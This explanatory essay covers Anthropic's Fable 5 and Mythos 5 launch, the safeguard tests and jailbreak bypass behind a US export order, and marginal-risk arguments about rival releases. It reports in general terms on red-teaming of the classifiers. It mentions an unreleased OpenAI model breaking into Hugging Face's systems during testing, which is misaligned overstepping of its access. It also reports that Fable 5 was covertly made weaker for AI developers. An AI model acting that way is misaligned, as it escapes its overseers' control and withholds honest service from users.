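Anthropic launched two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model. Anyone could buy Fable 5. It came with classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations for signs of misuse. If a classifier flags a request as about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or as part of an attempt to copy the model, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user.

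Anthropic reported that, in early data, it diverted requests in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. That figure is an average across all users. A biologist would have run into the block far more often, because Anthropic diverted most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones. It preferred an overly broad block to a later launch.

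Anthropic lifted the hacking safeguards on Mythos 5 and gave it only to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. It planned to let other security organisations apply, but its head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios it had no clear timeline. Both models cost 60% less than Mythos Preview.

Anthropic published the results of several tests of its safeguards, though each test left something out.

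| Test of Fable 5's safeguards | Result | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks, run by Anthropic | Fable 5 made no progress | Any attempt to evade the classifiers |
| A reward scheme for outside hackers, over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | The count covers only universal jailbreaks |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, sent by an outside partner | Fable 5 complied with none | Conversations longer than one message |
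| A brief first attempt by AISI | Progress towards a universal jailbreak | A longer attempt |

AISI's result was the least comfortable for Anthropic, because a government institute quickly made progress where the others had failed. Anthropic had conceded that it probably could not rule out universal jailbreaks, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch them before they were widely used. To help, it began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic.

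### Whether Anthropic kept its word

By its own account, Anthropic was carrying out its plan, since it now had the safeguards it had set in April as a condition for release. Axios saw a sharper change, in less than three months, from a model too disruptive for any existing safeguards to one with a public version.

The June release was a reversal if Anthropic had been withholding the model itself, but not if it had been withholding the ability to hack at the level of Mythos, which was still available only to selected organisations. Anthropic's April statements better support the second reading, since they gave hacking as the main reason for the restriction. The public got a strong model for programming, research and office work, which Anthropic had never called dangerous in itself.

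Anthropic was still its own judge, and the timing was convenient. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) noted that the launch came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing. Penn told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails." Anthropic later offered some evidence of the effort behind that confidence, writing that in the month before the launch it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards.

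Each rival explanation for the April decision had predicted something that now happened. The lower price fitted the theory that Anthropic had been short of computing power. So did the terms for subscribers, who could use Fable 5 at no extra cost only until 22 June and would then pay for it separately until Anthropic had enough capacity. The filing fitted the theory of a publicity campaign, and the classifier against copying fitted the theory that Anthropic was protecting its model from rivals. But neither a shortage of computing power nor a publicity campaign easily explains why Anthropic tolerated so many complaints about overblocking. As in April, danger and limited capacity together explain the decision better than either does alone.

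### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 was on sale for less than four days before the US government intervened. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past some of its safeguards and reported it to the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those from other companies. At least five more companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

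By Anthropic's account, the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a threat to national security without further details. Anthropic kept them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a Commerce Department letter barring foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. A script by Willison (2026) that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute got its last reply just before 10 p.m.

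Officials gave a different account in a Politico report quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. They said they had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and one called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by acting on the finding.

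Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The legal basis was uncertain, and the government did not publish the letter at the time. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal basis plausible on its face, because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, and the law has not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software remotely.

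The order is weak evidence that Fable 5 was dangerous, because the government had other disputes with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons, and the administration had labelled it a "supply chain risk". Officials had also approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. They suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan.

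R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* makes the related objection that a real security rule would have applied to the whole industry, since the same technique worked on GPT-5.5. An official had told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. AISI's later results give the official's position some support if the question is which model is best at hacking, but not if the government's evidence was the Amazon report, since weaker models could do everything described in it.

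On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, the version with fewer safeguards, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Tsai (2026) wrote that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to change officials' minds. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming work. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. The Commerce Department, which had issued the order, had found the old safeguards inadequate. But according to Anthropic, researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were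 extraordinarily strong.

### Arguing from what others already sell

On the evening of the order, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws found through the bypass were minor and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too. Two months earlier, it had said that Mythos was too good at hacking to sell. Critics had answered that cheap models could find many of the same flaws as Mythos, and Anthropic was now using a version of their argument.

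The blogger Manton Reece (2026) wrote that night that he did not think the shutdown was a marketing trick, because Anthropic seemed annoyed, but that telling everyone a model is dangerous "influences how people view it, whether significantly true or not." *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (Ars Technica, 2026) carried a Financial Times analysis of how often Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives had written about risk, regulation or restrictions that year. Anthropic used such words 5 times in every 1,000 and OpenAI 0.6 times. This difference helps explain why officials might have associated danger with Anthropic in particular, but it doesn't establish whether Anthropic wrote about danger too often or OpenAI too seldom.

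Anthropic answered the charge of inconsistency by saying that the Amazon researchers had reached different abilities from the ones it had withheld. In April it was worried about a model that could find flaws and build attacks better than anything else on sale. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 had identified several flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested could produce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The company said it had deliberately set the classifiers to block a wide range of probably harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, and that the bypass had let through only requests of this probably harmless kind.

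People outside the company supported this account. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the same things ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. The blogger Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, agreed that the bypass was narrow and of a type Anthropic had warned about in advance.

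The two positions are consistent, because a company can believe that its model is unusually dangerous and that a particular leak from it is not. But Anthropic's evidence does not show whether the bypass would have worked on harder tasks, which is what officials most needed to know. A task that Haiku 4.5 can do is too easy to settle that. The technique might have failed on anything more serious, as Anthropic maintained, or Amazon's researchers might not have asked for more. Anthropic also did not say in its post how it had run the comparison. This matters because Semgrep had shown in April that weaker models do much better when someone shows them where to look.

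Anthropic also made a much broader claim on 12 June, that its safeguards made the risks from Fable 5 "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry." This is an argument from marginal risk for the whole product, and it appeared only after the government had intervened. It is consistent with the launch post, in which Anthropic said the safeguards were strong enough, but readers of that post could not have known that the company was judging "strong enough" partly by what its competitors sold.

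The company has since proposed making such comparisons standard. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The first of its four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond widely available tools. The others are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can use it in a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. On this scale, a jailbreak becomes less severe as rival models improve, even if it exposes the same abilities.

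In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, the security expert Schneier (2026) called the April announcement "obviously self-serving" but still took the capability seriously. He thought Fable 5 stood out because it needed so little help. With other models, a programmer had to build a harness, ordinary software that directs the model and gives it tools, whereas Fable 5 could take a difficult goal from a novice and work out how to achieve it. If he is right, comparing what two models can do when experts use them understates the difference between them, because the newer one gives more people the same ability. He also assumed that other leading models were at most a few months behind and openly available ones less than a year, so any ban could achieve only a short delay.

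### Thompson's argument

In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson raised the cynics' question of why Anthropic released Fable 5 at all if Mythos was so dangerous, and why it fought a government that was doing what Anthropic claimed to want. He answered that the company sincerely believes its safety arguments and that they also happen to suit its business.

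Thompson argues that AI companies risk becoming interchangeable suppliers because competitors soon copy the models they spend tens of billions of dollars on. They can avoid this by dealing directly with users, replacing other companies' software and collecting data about how people work. He finds that several decisions Anthropic explained by safety also serve one of these ends. For example, keeping customers' data for 30 days helps to catch jailbreaks, but the data would also be very valuable for training. He expects Anthropic to restrict its API too, again citing safety, while steering users to its own products.

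Thompson's best example is a restriction that received less attention outside the industry than the one on hacking. At launch, Anthropic secretly made Fable 5 less effective for people using it to build advanced language models. The system card, which he quotes, justified this on the grounds that speeding up other developers might produce equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic soon abandoned the secrecy and now openly hands such requests to Opus 4.8. The safety reason is coherent, but the restriction disadvantages Anthropic's competitors, and the customers who were getting worse answers could not have known.

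Thompson thinks Anthropic is sincere. He writes that its safety justifications work because "to Anthropic, they aren't justifications." Researchers who fear powerful AI want to work there, and the company doesn't have to choose between its mission and its revenue. He compares Anthropic with Apple, which presents its self-serving decisions as good for users and is often right. He respects this sincerity but also fears it, because people convinced of their good intentions can justify almost anything.

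The AI researcher Goertzel reached a similar view in *The Anthropic Fable Farce*, where he suspected that the April warning was "a blend of sincere concern and shrewd positioning."

Thompson's claim that every safety policy turns out to be great for business is too strong. Overblocking annoyed customers, and the data rule broke with terms that some businesses had relied on. Anthropic knew about both problems beforehand. The shutdown hurt it more, because it lost its best product for over two weeks while preparing to list its shares. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic had invited the government's scrutiny by loudly advertising what Mythos could do. That scrutiny was a drawback of warning people, but Anthropic probably did not foresee it in April, so it is weak evidence about the company's motives at that time.

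Another of Thompson's predictions has not held up so far. He suspected that Anthropic would eventually train on the data it kept, unless many customers left over the data rule. By November the company was instead moving toward keeping less data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a planned system that will run the safety checks on data stored by the customer, so that Anthropic doesn't need to keep it. In the meantime, eligible businesses can use the model without any retention. Perhaps enough customers objected to make the rule bad for business, which would fit his broader theory.

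Thompson's largest claim, that Anthropic's leaders think only they should have the final say over AI, has the least support. Days before the order, Amodei argued in an essay that governments should be able to block a model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei had also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, so he could object to the letter without abandoning his position. Unwillingness to help competitors is ordinary commercial behaviour and does not by itself show an ambition to control the whole field.

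The argument is partly right, because a decision that serves both safety and profit can't show which one motivated the company. Anthropic's staff may not know either, since they seldom have to choose between the two.

### Who can use these models now

Anthropic has since updated each model twice. The latest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026. They are again one model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

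| Date | Model | Who could use it | Price per million tokens, read / written |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | About 50 selected organisations | $25 / $125 |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | Anyone, with hacking and biology requests diverted | $10 / $50 |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview | $10 / $50 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | Anyone, with many hacking and biology requests diverted | $8 / $40 |
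| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | Organisations that pass a review for security or life-science work | $8 / $40 |

The main change since June is that an organisation can now apply for a model with fewer safeguards through one of two verification programmes, without being one of Anthropic's chosen partners. Anthropic has also revised Fable 5's biology block so that it interrupts far fewer harmless requests.

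Anthropic still keeps its models' full hacking abilities from the general public, and this restriction now covers more than its top model. With its safeguards switched off, Opus 5.5, which the company recommends for everyday work, scored higher than Mythos 5.1 on both hacking tests for which Anthropic published figures (67.6% to 61.7% and 81.3% to 78.3%). Security teams must apply to use those abilities in Opus 5.5, as they do for Mythos.

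## How a hazard can shrink between the warning and the release

Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026 because of what it could do for hackers. By November anyone could download a model that hacked about as well as Mythos 5 on some tests. The ability had not become less dangerous, but keeping one more copy of it from the public now protected fewer people. Marginal harm captures this change. It is the expected harm if a developer releases a model, minus the expected harm if it doesn't:

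$$\text{marginal harm} = E[\text{harm} \mid \text{release}] - E[\text{harm} \mid \text{no release}]$$

$E$ stands for an average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Four kinds of change can make the result smaller between a warning and a release.

| What changes | Effect on the calculation | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalents become available elsewhere | Harm without the release rises | Whether attackers can really get the rival model, and how both models score on the same tests |
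| Defenders use the interval | Harm falls, mostly in the case where the developer releases | How many flaws have fixes, and how many users have installed them |
| Safeguards change the product | Harm with the release falls | How long outsiders need to get past the safeguards |
| New evidence lowers the estimate | Only the estimate changes | Whether the developer published its tests, and said beforehand which results would matter |

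Once equivalents are available elsewhere, releasing a withheld system adds less harm because the world is already more dangerous. Repairs and working safeguards remove some of the danger. New evidence can lower the estimate of the danger without reducing the danger itself, since the extra danger never existed if the lower estimate is right.

### Five small additions

Suppose that five developers each release a model with the same hacking ability. The numbers here are invented. The first release adds 100 units of expected harm, because it gives attackers something they did not have. Each later one adds only 10, perhaps because it reaches a few more people. The total is

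$$100 + (4 \times 10) = 140$$

Each of the four later developers can truthfully call its own addition small, but together the four releases add 40 units to the original 100.

If the models are interchangeable, the developer that went first can soon make the same argument. Once all five models are out, withdrawing any one of them would prevent only 10 units of harm. Those five reductions add up to 50 units, but releasing none of the models would have prevented 140. No developer can prevent the other 90 alone. A marginal calculation therefore suits a company that has no influence over its rivals, but it understates the harm that a regulator could prevent by restraining all five.

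The fifth model can still do everything the first could. Its developer may be right that withholding it would achieve little, but the other four models are not evidence that the ability is harmless.

If a rival is certain to publish an equivalent in five months, a developer that releases first mainly brings the harm forward by five months. How much that matters depends on what people could do with those months.

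### How long a lead in hacking lasts

Open-weight models are the most important equivalents to a withheld model, because nobody can recall them and users can remove their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models. The institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

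The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI matched the best closed models of four months earlier, including Claude Opus 4.6. On the 32-step attack on a simulated company that AISI had also used to test Mythos, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its methods to get the most out of them.

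The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run at the simulated company cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did worse.

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. In October, Barry estimated for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that its cyber scores matched those of closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. That lag is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two groups used different tests, so the estimate doesn't show that the gap was widening again. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists shorter lags for AI abilities in general, about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

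By December the gap had broadly held, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI had published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after the release of Mythos 5. The two models performed about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security, though neither completed the hardest network.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
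|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Several | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5, counting from Mythos 5 to the published weights |

A steady gap still lets attackers do more each month, because the open models keep improving along with the closed ones.

In late June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had already caught up with Mythos. But AISI's results put the best open model of that month at most level with Opus 4.6, which was far worse than Mythos at building exploits. Uren was right that open models were catching up, but probably a few months early. In June, withholding Mythos's full hacking ability still denied some capability to attackers who could not get past the safeguards on GPT-5.5.

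On 29 September, Anthropic declared the lead over, writing that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). In the company's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. If Barry's estimate counts back from GLM-5.3's release, it puts that model on a par with models from January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos. Anthropic may therefore have slightly overrated GLM-5.3. It competes with Zhipu, and its own safeguards look more valuable if a free rival model seems dangerous. Any overrating hardly mattered by November, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had removed most of the doubt that models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived.

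### What defenders did with the time

According to Fasano and colleagues, the organisations in Project Glasswing used their head start to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The number of flaws fixed is a better measure of protection. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in early November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Horne credited AI in general, so these figures do not measure what early access to Mythos achieved.

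Fixes also help attackers for a while. Firefox's developers publish the code for a fix before most users receive the update, and anyone who studies the change can work out what was wrong. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox this way, for about $1,000 of computing each. An attacker could have read a victim's files and stolen saved passwords just by getting the victim to open a web page. Fixing more flaws gives attackers more of these opportunities, so NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* urged organisations to get ready to install far more updates.

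OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period a "defender's window", when AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. But the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker can let a program act alone and accept its mistakes, whereas a hospital that lets one reconfigure its network may shut down its own wards. A month of access is therefore probably worth less to a defender than to an attacker.

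By late November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* had described a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reported that the attackers were using software that lets a model carry out much of an attack by itself, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack that compromised the European Commission.

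The agency added, however, that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel." It said AI needs only minutes to find mistakes that people used to overlook for years, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected API. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The programs are also noisy and so easy to detect, at least for now.

The rise supports the general warning that capable models would lead to more attacks. It gives less support to Anthropic's claim about Mythos, which was about unknown flaws and the skill to exploit them. Attackers who find a forgotten key don't need that skill, and the repairs from Project Glasswing don't stop them. The rise fits the timing of GLM-5.3's release in August, but the attack programs and the resold access could also explain it.

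Earlier in November, British officials had said that exploitation had not yet risen in step with the number of flaws that software makers were fixing. Perhaps the fixes were working, or perhaps attackers had no reason to try anything difficult while easy targets remained. The public figures fit both explanations, but only the first would suggest that the time between the warning and the release had done much to reduce the hazard.

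### Better safeguards and better estimates

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes several claims a developer can make about its safeguards: that malicious users will be unable to get dangerous help from the model, that the developer will catch them before they do too much damage, or that only people who will not misuse the model get access to it. Outsiders can test the first claim by attacking the safeguards, as several groups did with Fable 5.

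The claim about catching people is harder to check. Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts, only some of those it had banned, that were banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The analysis shows that Anthropic catches people, but not how many it misses. Illegal resellers weaken both this claim and the one about trusted access, because the person using an account may not be the person the company approved.

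New evidence is the easiest of the four changes for a developer to claim, because the company usually chooses the tests and sees the results before deciding what to publish. OpenAI published enough about its partners' studies of GPT-2 and its own attack on gpt-oss for critics to examine and dispute the evidence, which they cannot do when a developer changes its mind privately.

Outsiders can also check whether a developer's estimates of danger ever go up, because a company whose new evidence is always reassuring deserves more suspicion. OpenAI's estimate went up in 2026. In August the company thought its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking, the higher of its two danger thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported on 1 September that further tests had confirmed this and that the model needed stronger safeguards.

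The Preparedness Framework also treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get better results from the same model. By that standard, a developer should give less weight to a low score than to a high one.

### Secrecy with an end date

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a long-standing practice in computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a deadline for publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, gives makers 90 days. If the maker issues a fix in time, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the update. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists.

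When a researcher publishes a flaw on the last day, nobody concludes that the flaw was harmless or the earlier secrecy dishonest, because everyone knew the date and the researcher chose it before knowing how the maker would respond. Anthropic accepted such a deadline for the flaws that Mythos found, set at 135 days after telling the maker. The last possible date for anything it had reported by 7 April was 20 August. Anthropic set no date for releasing the model itself, only a condition about safeguards.

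A fixed date is easy to check, but the danger may not have shrunk by then. Setting a condition instead follows the danger more closely, though someone has to decide whether the developer has met it. Deadlines work partly by putting pressure on the one company that can repair the flaw. No single company can repair everything that a hacking model might attack, so a deadline for releasing such a model would create less useful pressure. The Firefox experiment suggests that even the traditional arrangement is becoming less effective, because an attacker with GLM-5.3 can work from the fix without waiting for the researcher's write-up.

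The US government restricts exports of certain goods for national security, but a restriction may no longer make sense if the buyer can get an equivalent from another country. US export law calls this "foreign availability". Under the regulations, it depends on whether the foreign product is of comparable quality, whether the restricted country can obtain it, and whether there is enough of it to make the American restriction ineffective. In 1989 the Commerce Department lifted controls on a class of desktop computers after finding that Soviet-bloc buyers could get similar machines elsewhere.

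The President can keep a restriction on a product that is available abroad if lifting it would harm national security, so the law does not treat a product as safe just because it is available. Officials therefore have to consider separately whether the control still works and whether the product is dangerous. AI companies and their critics often treat these two questions as one.

The same tests are useful for AI models. Downloadable weights pass the test of quantity because copies cost almost nothing. A hosted model of comparable quality may still be unavailable to attackers if its safeguards work. GLM-5.3 was therefore a better reason for another developer to relax its restrictions than GPT-5.5 had been in April. Export law lets an exporter submit evidence of foreign availability but leaves the decision to the Commerce Department, whereas AI companies' own policies leave it to the company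 that would profit from a finding of availability.

### Clauses about rivals' releases

OpenAI's April 2025 clause lets the company lower its safeguards, on three conditions, if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared.

The clause covers systems at the Critical level as well as the lower High level, so a rival's reckless release could in principle lead OpenAI to relax its safeguards for the most dangerous models it makes. It does not require OpenAI to restore those safeguards if the rival later adds some. OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments," meaning what other companies have already released, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The promise of a public acknowledgement does not apply to that step. OpenAI does promise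 to publish its reasons for major releases, but a reader might not be able to tell how much a rival's model had influenced the decision.

OpenAI may soon replace the clause. In May 2026 it wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework because of Astra's abilities and because an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing. On 1 September it was still judging Astra by the old framework and linking to the April 2025 announcement. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned a framework in progress for its new training practices. Anthropic reports on overall risk as well as marginal risk, which at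 least gives readers a chance to notice when small additions add up.

The best argument for such clauses is that unilateral restraint can have large drawbacks and protect few people. In the invented example, the fifth developer prevents 10 units of harm by holding back, but may deny defenders a tool while attackers use the other four developers' tools. A rule that ignored this could also drive careful companies out of the market, leaving it to careless ones. A company would probably respond to its rivals even without a written clause, but a company with one has at least told the public what it will do and promised to announce it.

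The best argument against them is the total of 140. If every developer has a clause like OpenAI's, one careless release gives all of them a reason to relax their safeguards, and each can truthfully say that it adds little risk. The promise to stay more protective than the rival does little to slow this when the rival is GLM-5.3, since almost any working safeguard would be more protective. OpenAI still has to find that overall risk would not "meaningfully" increase, but it has not said how large an increase would count, so it would be hard to tell if the company lowered that standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, makes a similar complaint about how sure the company has to be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment."

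Developers may also be tempted to relax their monitoring. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds about 20% to the computing they need. A competitor that skips such monitoring can use that computing for something else.

So far OpenAI's conduct does not support the critics' fear. GLM-5.3 looks like the kind of release the clause describes, yet within weeks OpenAI announced stronger safeguards for Astra. But this was not a hard test, because Astra was probably well ahead of GLM-5.3, and a weaker rival gives a developer little reason to relax the safeguards on a stronger model. The clause will matter more when a model as capable as Astra is free to download.

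Companies could limit the damage from these clauses without having to withhold a model when everyone already has an equivalent. They could measure each release against a fixed starting point as well as against the latest rival. In the example, the fifth developer would then have to report both its own 10 units and the running total of 140. OpenAI already uses a fixed starting point for biological help, which it compares with the tools of 2021. An outside body could also decide whether a rival's model is equivalent, as the Commerce Department does for exports.

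## Telling a pretext from a hazard that faded

A company could follow a rule about rivals' releases exactly and still have invented the danger it first warned of. Outsiders who suspect this have to judge whether a respectable reason for a decision was the real one. American courts have worked on the same problem for decades, mostly in cases about employers and government departments, and some of their methods apply to AI companies.

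### How courts infer a hidden reason

In 1995 a toilet seat manufacturer fired Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor who had worked there for 40 years. The company said it fired him because he kept poor attendance records. Reeves sued for age discrimination and produced evidence that he had kept them properly. Many of the supposed errors were 7 a.m. arrival times that he had filled in by hand because the time clock often failed to read workers' cards. He also testified that the manager behind his dismissal had told him he was so old he "must have come over on the Mayflower."

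A jury believed Reeves, but an appeals court overturned its verdict. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products, Inc.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously sided with him. It held that jurors who find an employer's explanation false may infer that the employer is covering up discrimination, partly because the employer is best placed to give the real reason. But jurors do not have to infer this, because an employer may lie to hide something else. They must also believe that discrimination was the real reason.

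The EEOC, the US agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, has issued guidance on retaliation against employees who complain. It lists evidence that usually matters, including suspicious timing, better treatment of someone in the same position, and changing explanations. A changed explanation counts for less if the employer can credibly account for the change, for example by pointing to something it has since learned.

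In the best-known recent case, the US commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced in 2018 that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal papers showed that Ross had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was then considering that law. His policy director considered it his task to "find the best rationale." Officials first tried to get two offices that do not enforce the Voting Rights Act to request the data. The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after Ross personally contacted the attorney general.

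In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a U.S. Supreme Court majority found a "significant mismatch" between the decision and the reason given for it, and returned the matter to the department. The vote was five to four, according to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York*.

The majority made it hard to establish a pretext. Courts may not reject a stated reason merely because officials also had unstated ones, and Ross lost because the only reason he gave appeared contrived. Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented on this point, described the ruling as a finding that the stated reason had played no part in the decision. The Supreme Court also held that the evidence before Ross could reasonably have supported asking the question. A decision can therefore be defensible even when the official reason for it is false. Similarly, a hazard can be real even when the company warning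 of it does not care about it.

Courts also deal with mixed motives. In many retaliation cases, the employee must show that the employer would not have acted "but for" the forbidden motive, though it need not be the only motive. The EEOC quotes the example of a man who is poisoned when several diseases have already weakened him. The poison caused his death if he would have lived without it, even though the diseases contributed. By the same reasoning, fear of misuse can be a real cause of a developer's decision even if the hope of publicity also contributed.

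By this standard, Anthropic's decision about Mythos has two parts. A shortage of servers might have been enough to prevent a wide release, but fear of hackers probably determined the terms of access.

### Where the comparison fails

In the census case, the first file that the government produced included the Justice Department's letter asking for the question, but not the history behind the letter. That history came out in more than 12,000 further pages, after a judge ordered the government to complete the file. Readers of a company's blog posts see only the reasons the company chose to publish, and they cannot order it to hand over the rest.

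A federal agency also has to explain its decisions, but a company may delay a product without giving a reason, so a company's silence proves less. Reeves had to prove one forbidden motive, whereas a developer may have several possible motives, such as publicity, capacity or fear of lawsuits, and most of them are legal. Even proof that the developer did not believe its warning would not show which of these motives explained its conduct.

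The largest difference is that an employer has to explain one past event, while the danger from releasing a model changes from month to month. A developer that gives the same explanation after its rivals have caught up may be less honest than one that changes it. When an explanation shifts, outsiders should therefore look for new facts that could account for the change, and treat it as evidence of pretext only if they find none.

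### Six tests

With those differences in mind, the legal methods suggest five questions about a reversal. A sixth comes from the idea that a costly signal is hard to fake.

1. Did the developer state its conditions for release beforehand? Courts normally judge officials by the explanation they gave at the time, which stops them from inventing a better one later.
2. Did those conditions change, or only the market? A release that follows a rival's launch and nothing else is the equivalent of suspicious timing.
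3. Did the developer publish evidence with the release? New information can justify a new decision, but outsiders need to see it.
4. Did the stated reason stay the same?
5. Did the developer treat material of no commercial value alike? If danger decides what a company releases, it should apply the same standard to things it cannot sell.
6. Did the developer bear a cost by waiting?

In the table, "unknown" means the public evidence does not settle the question. OpenAI's Voice Engine represents voice cloning because it has the fullest record.

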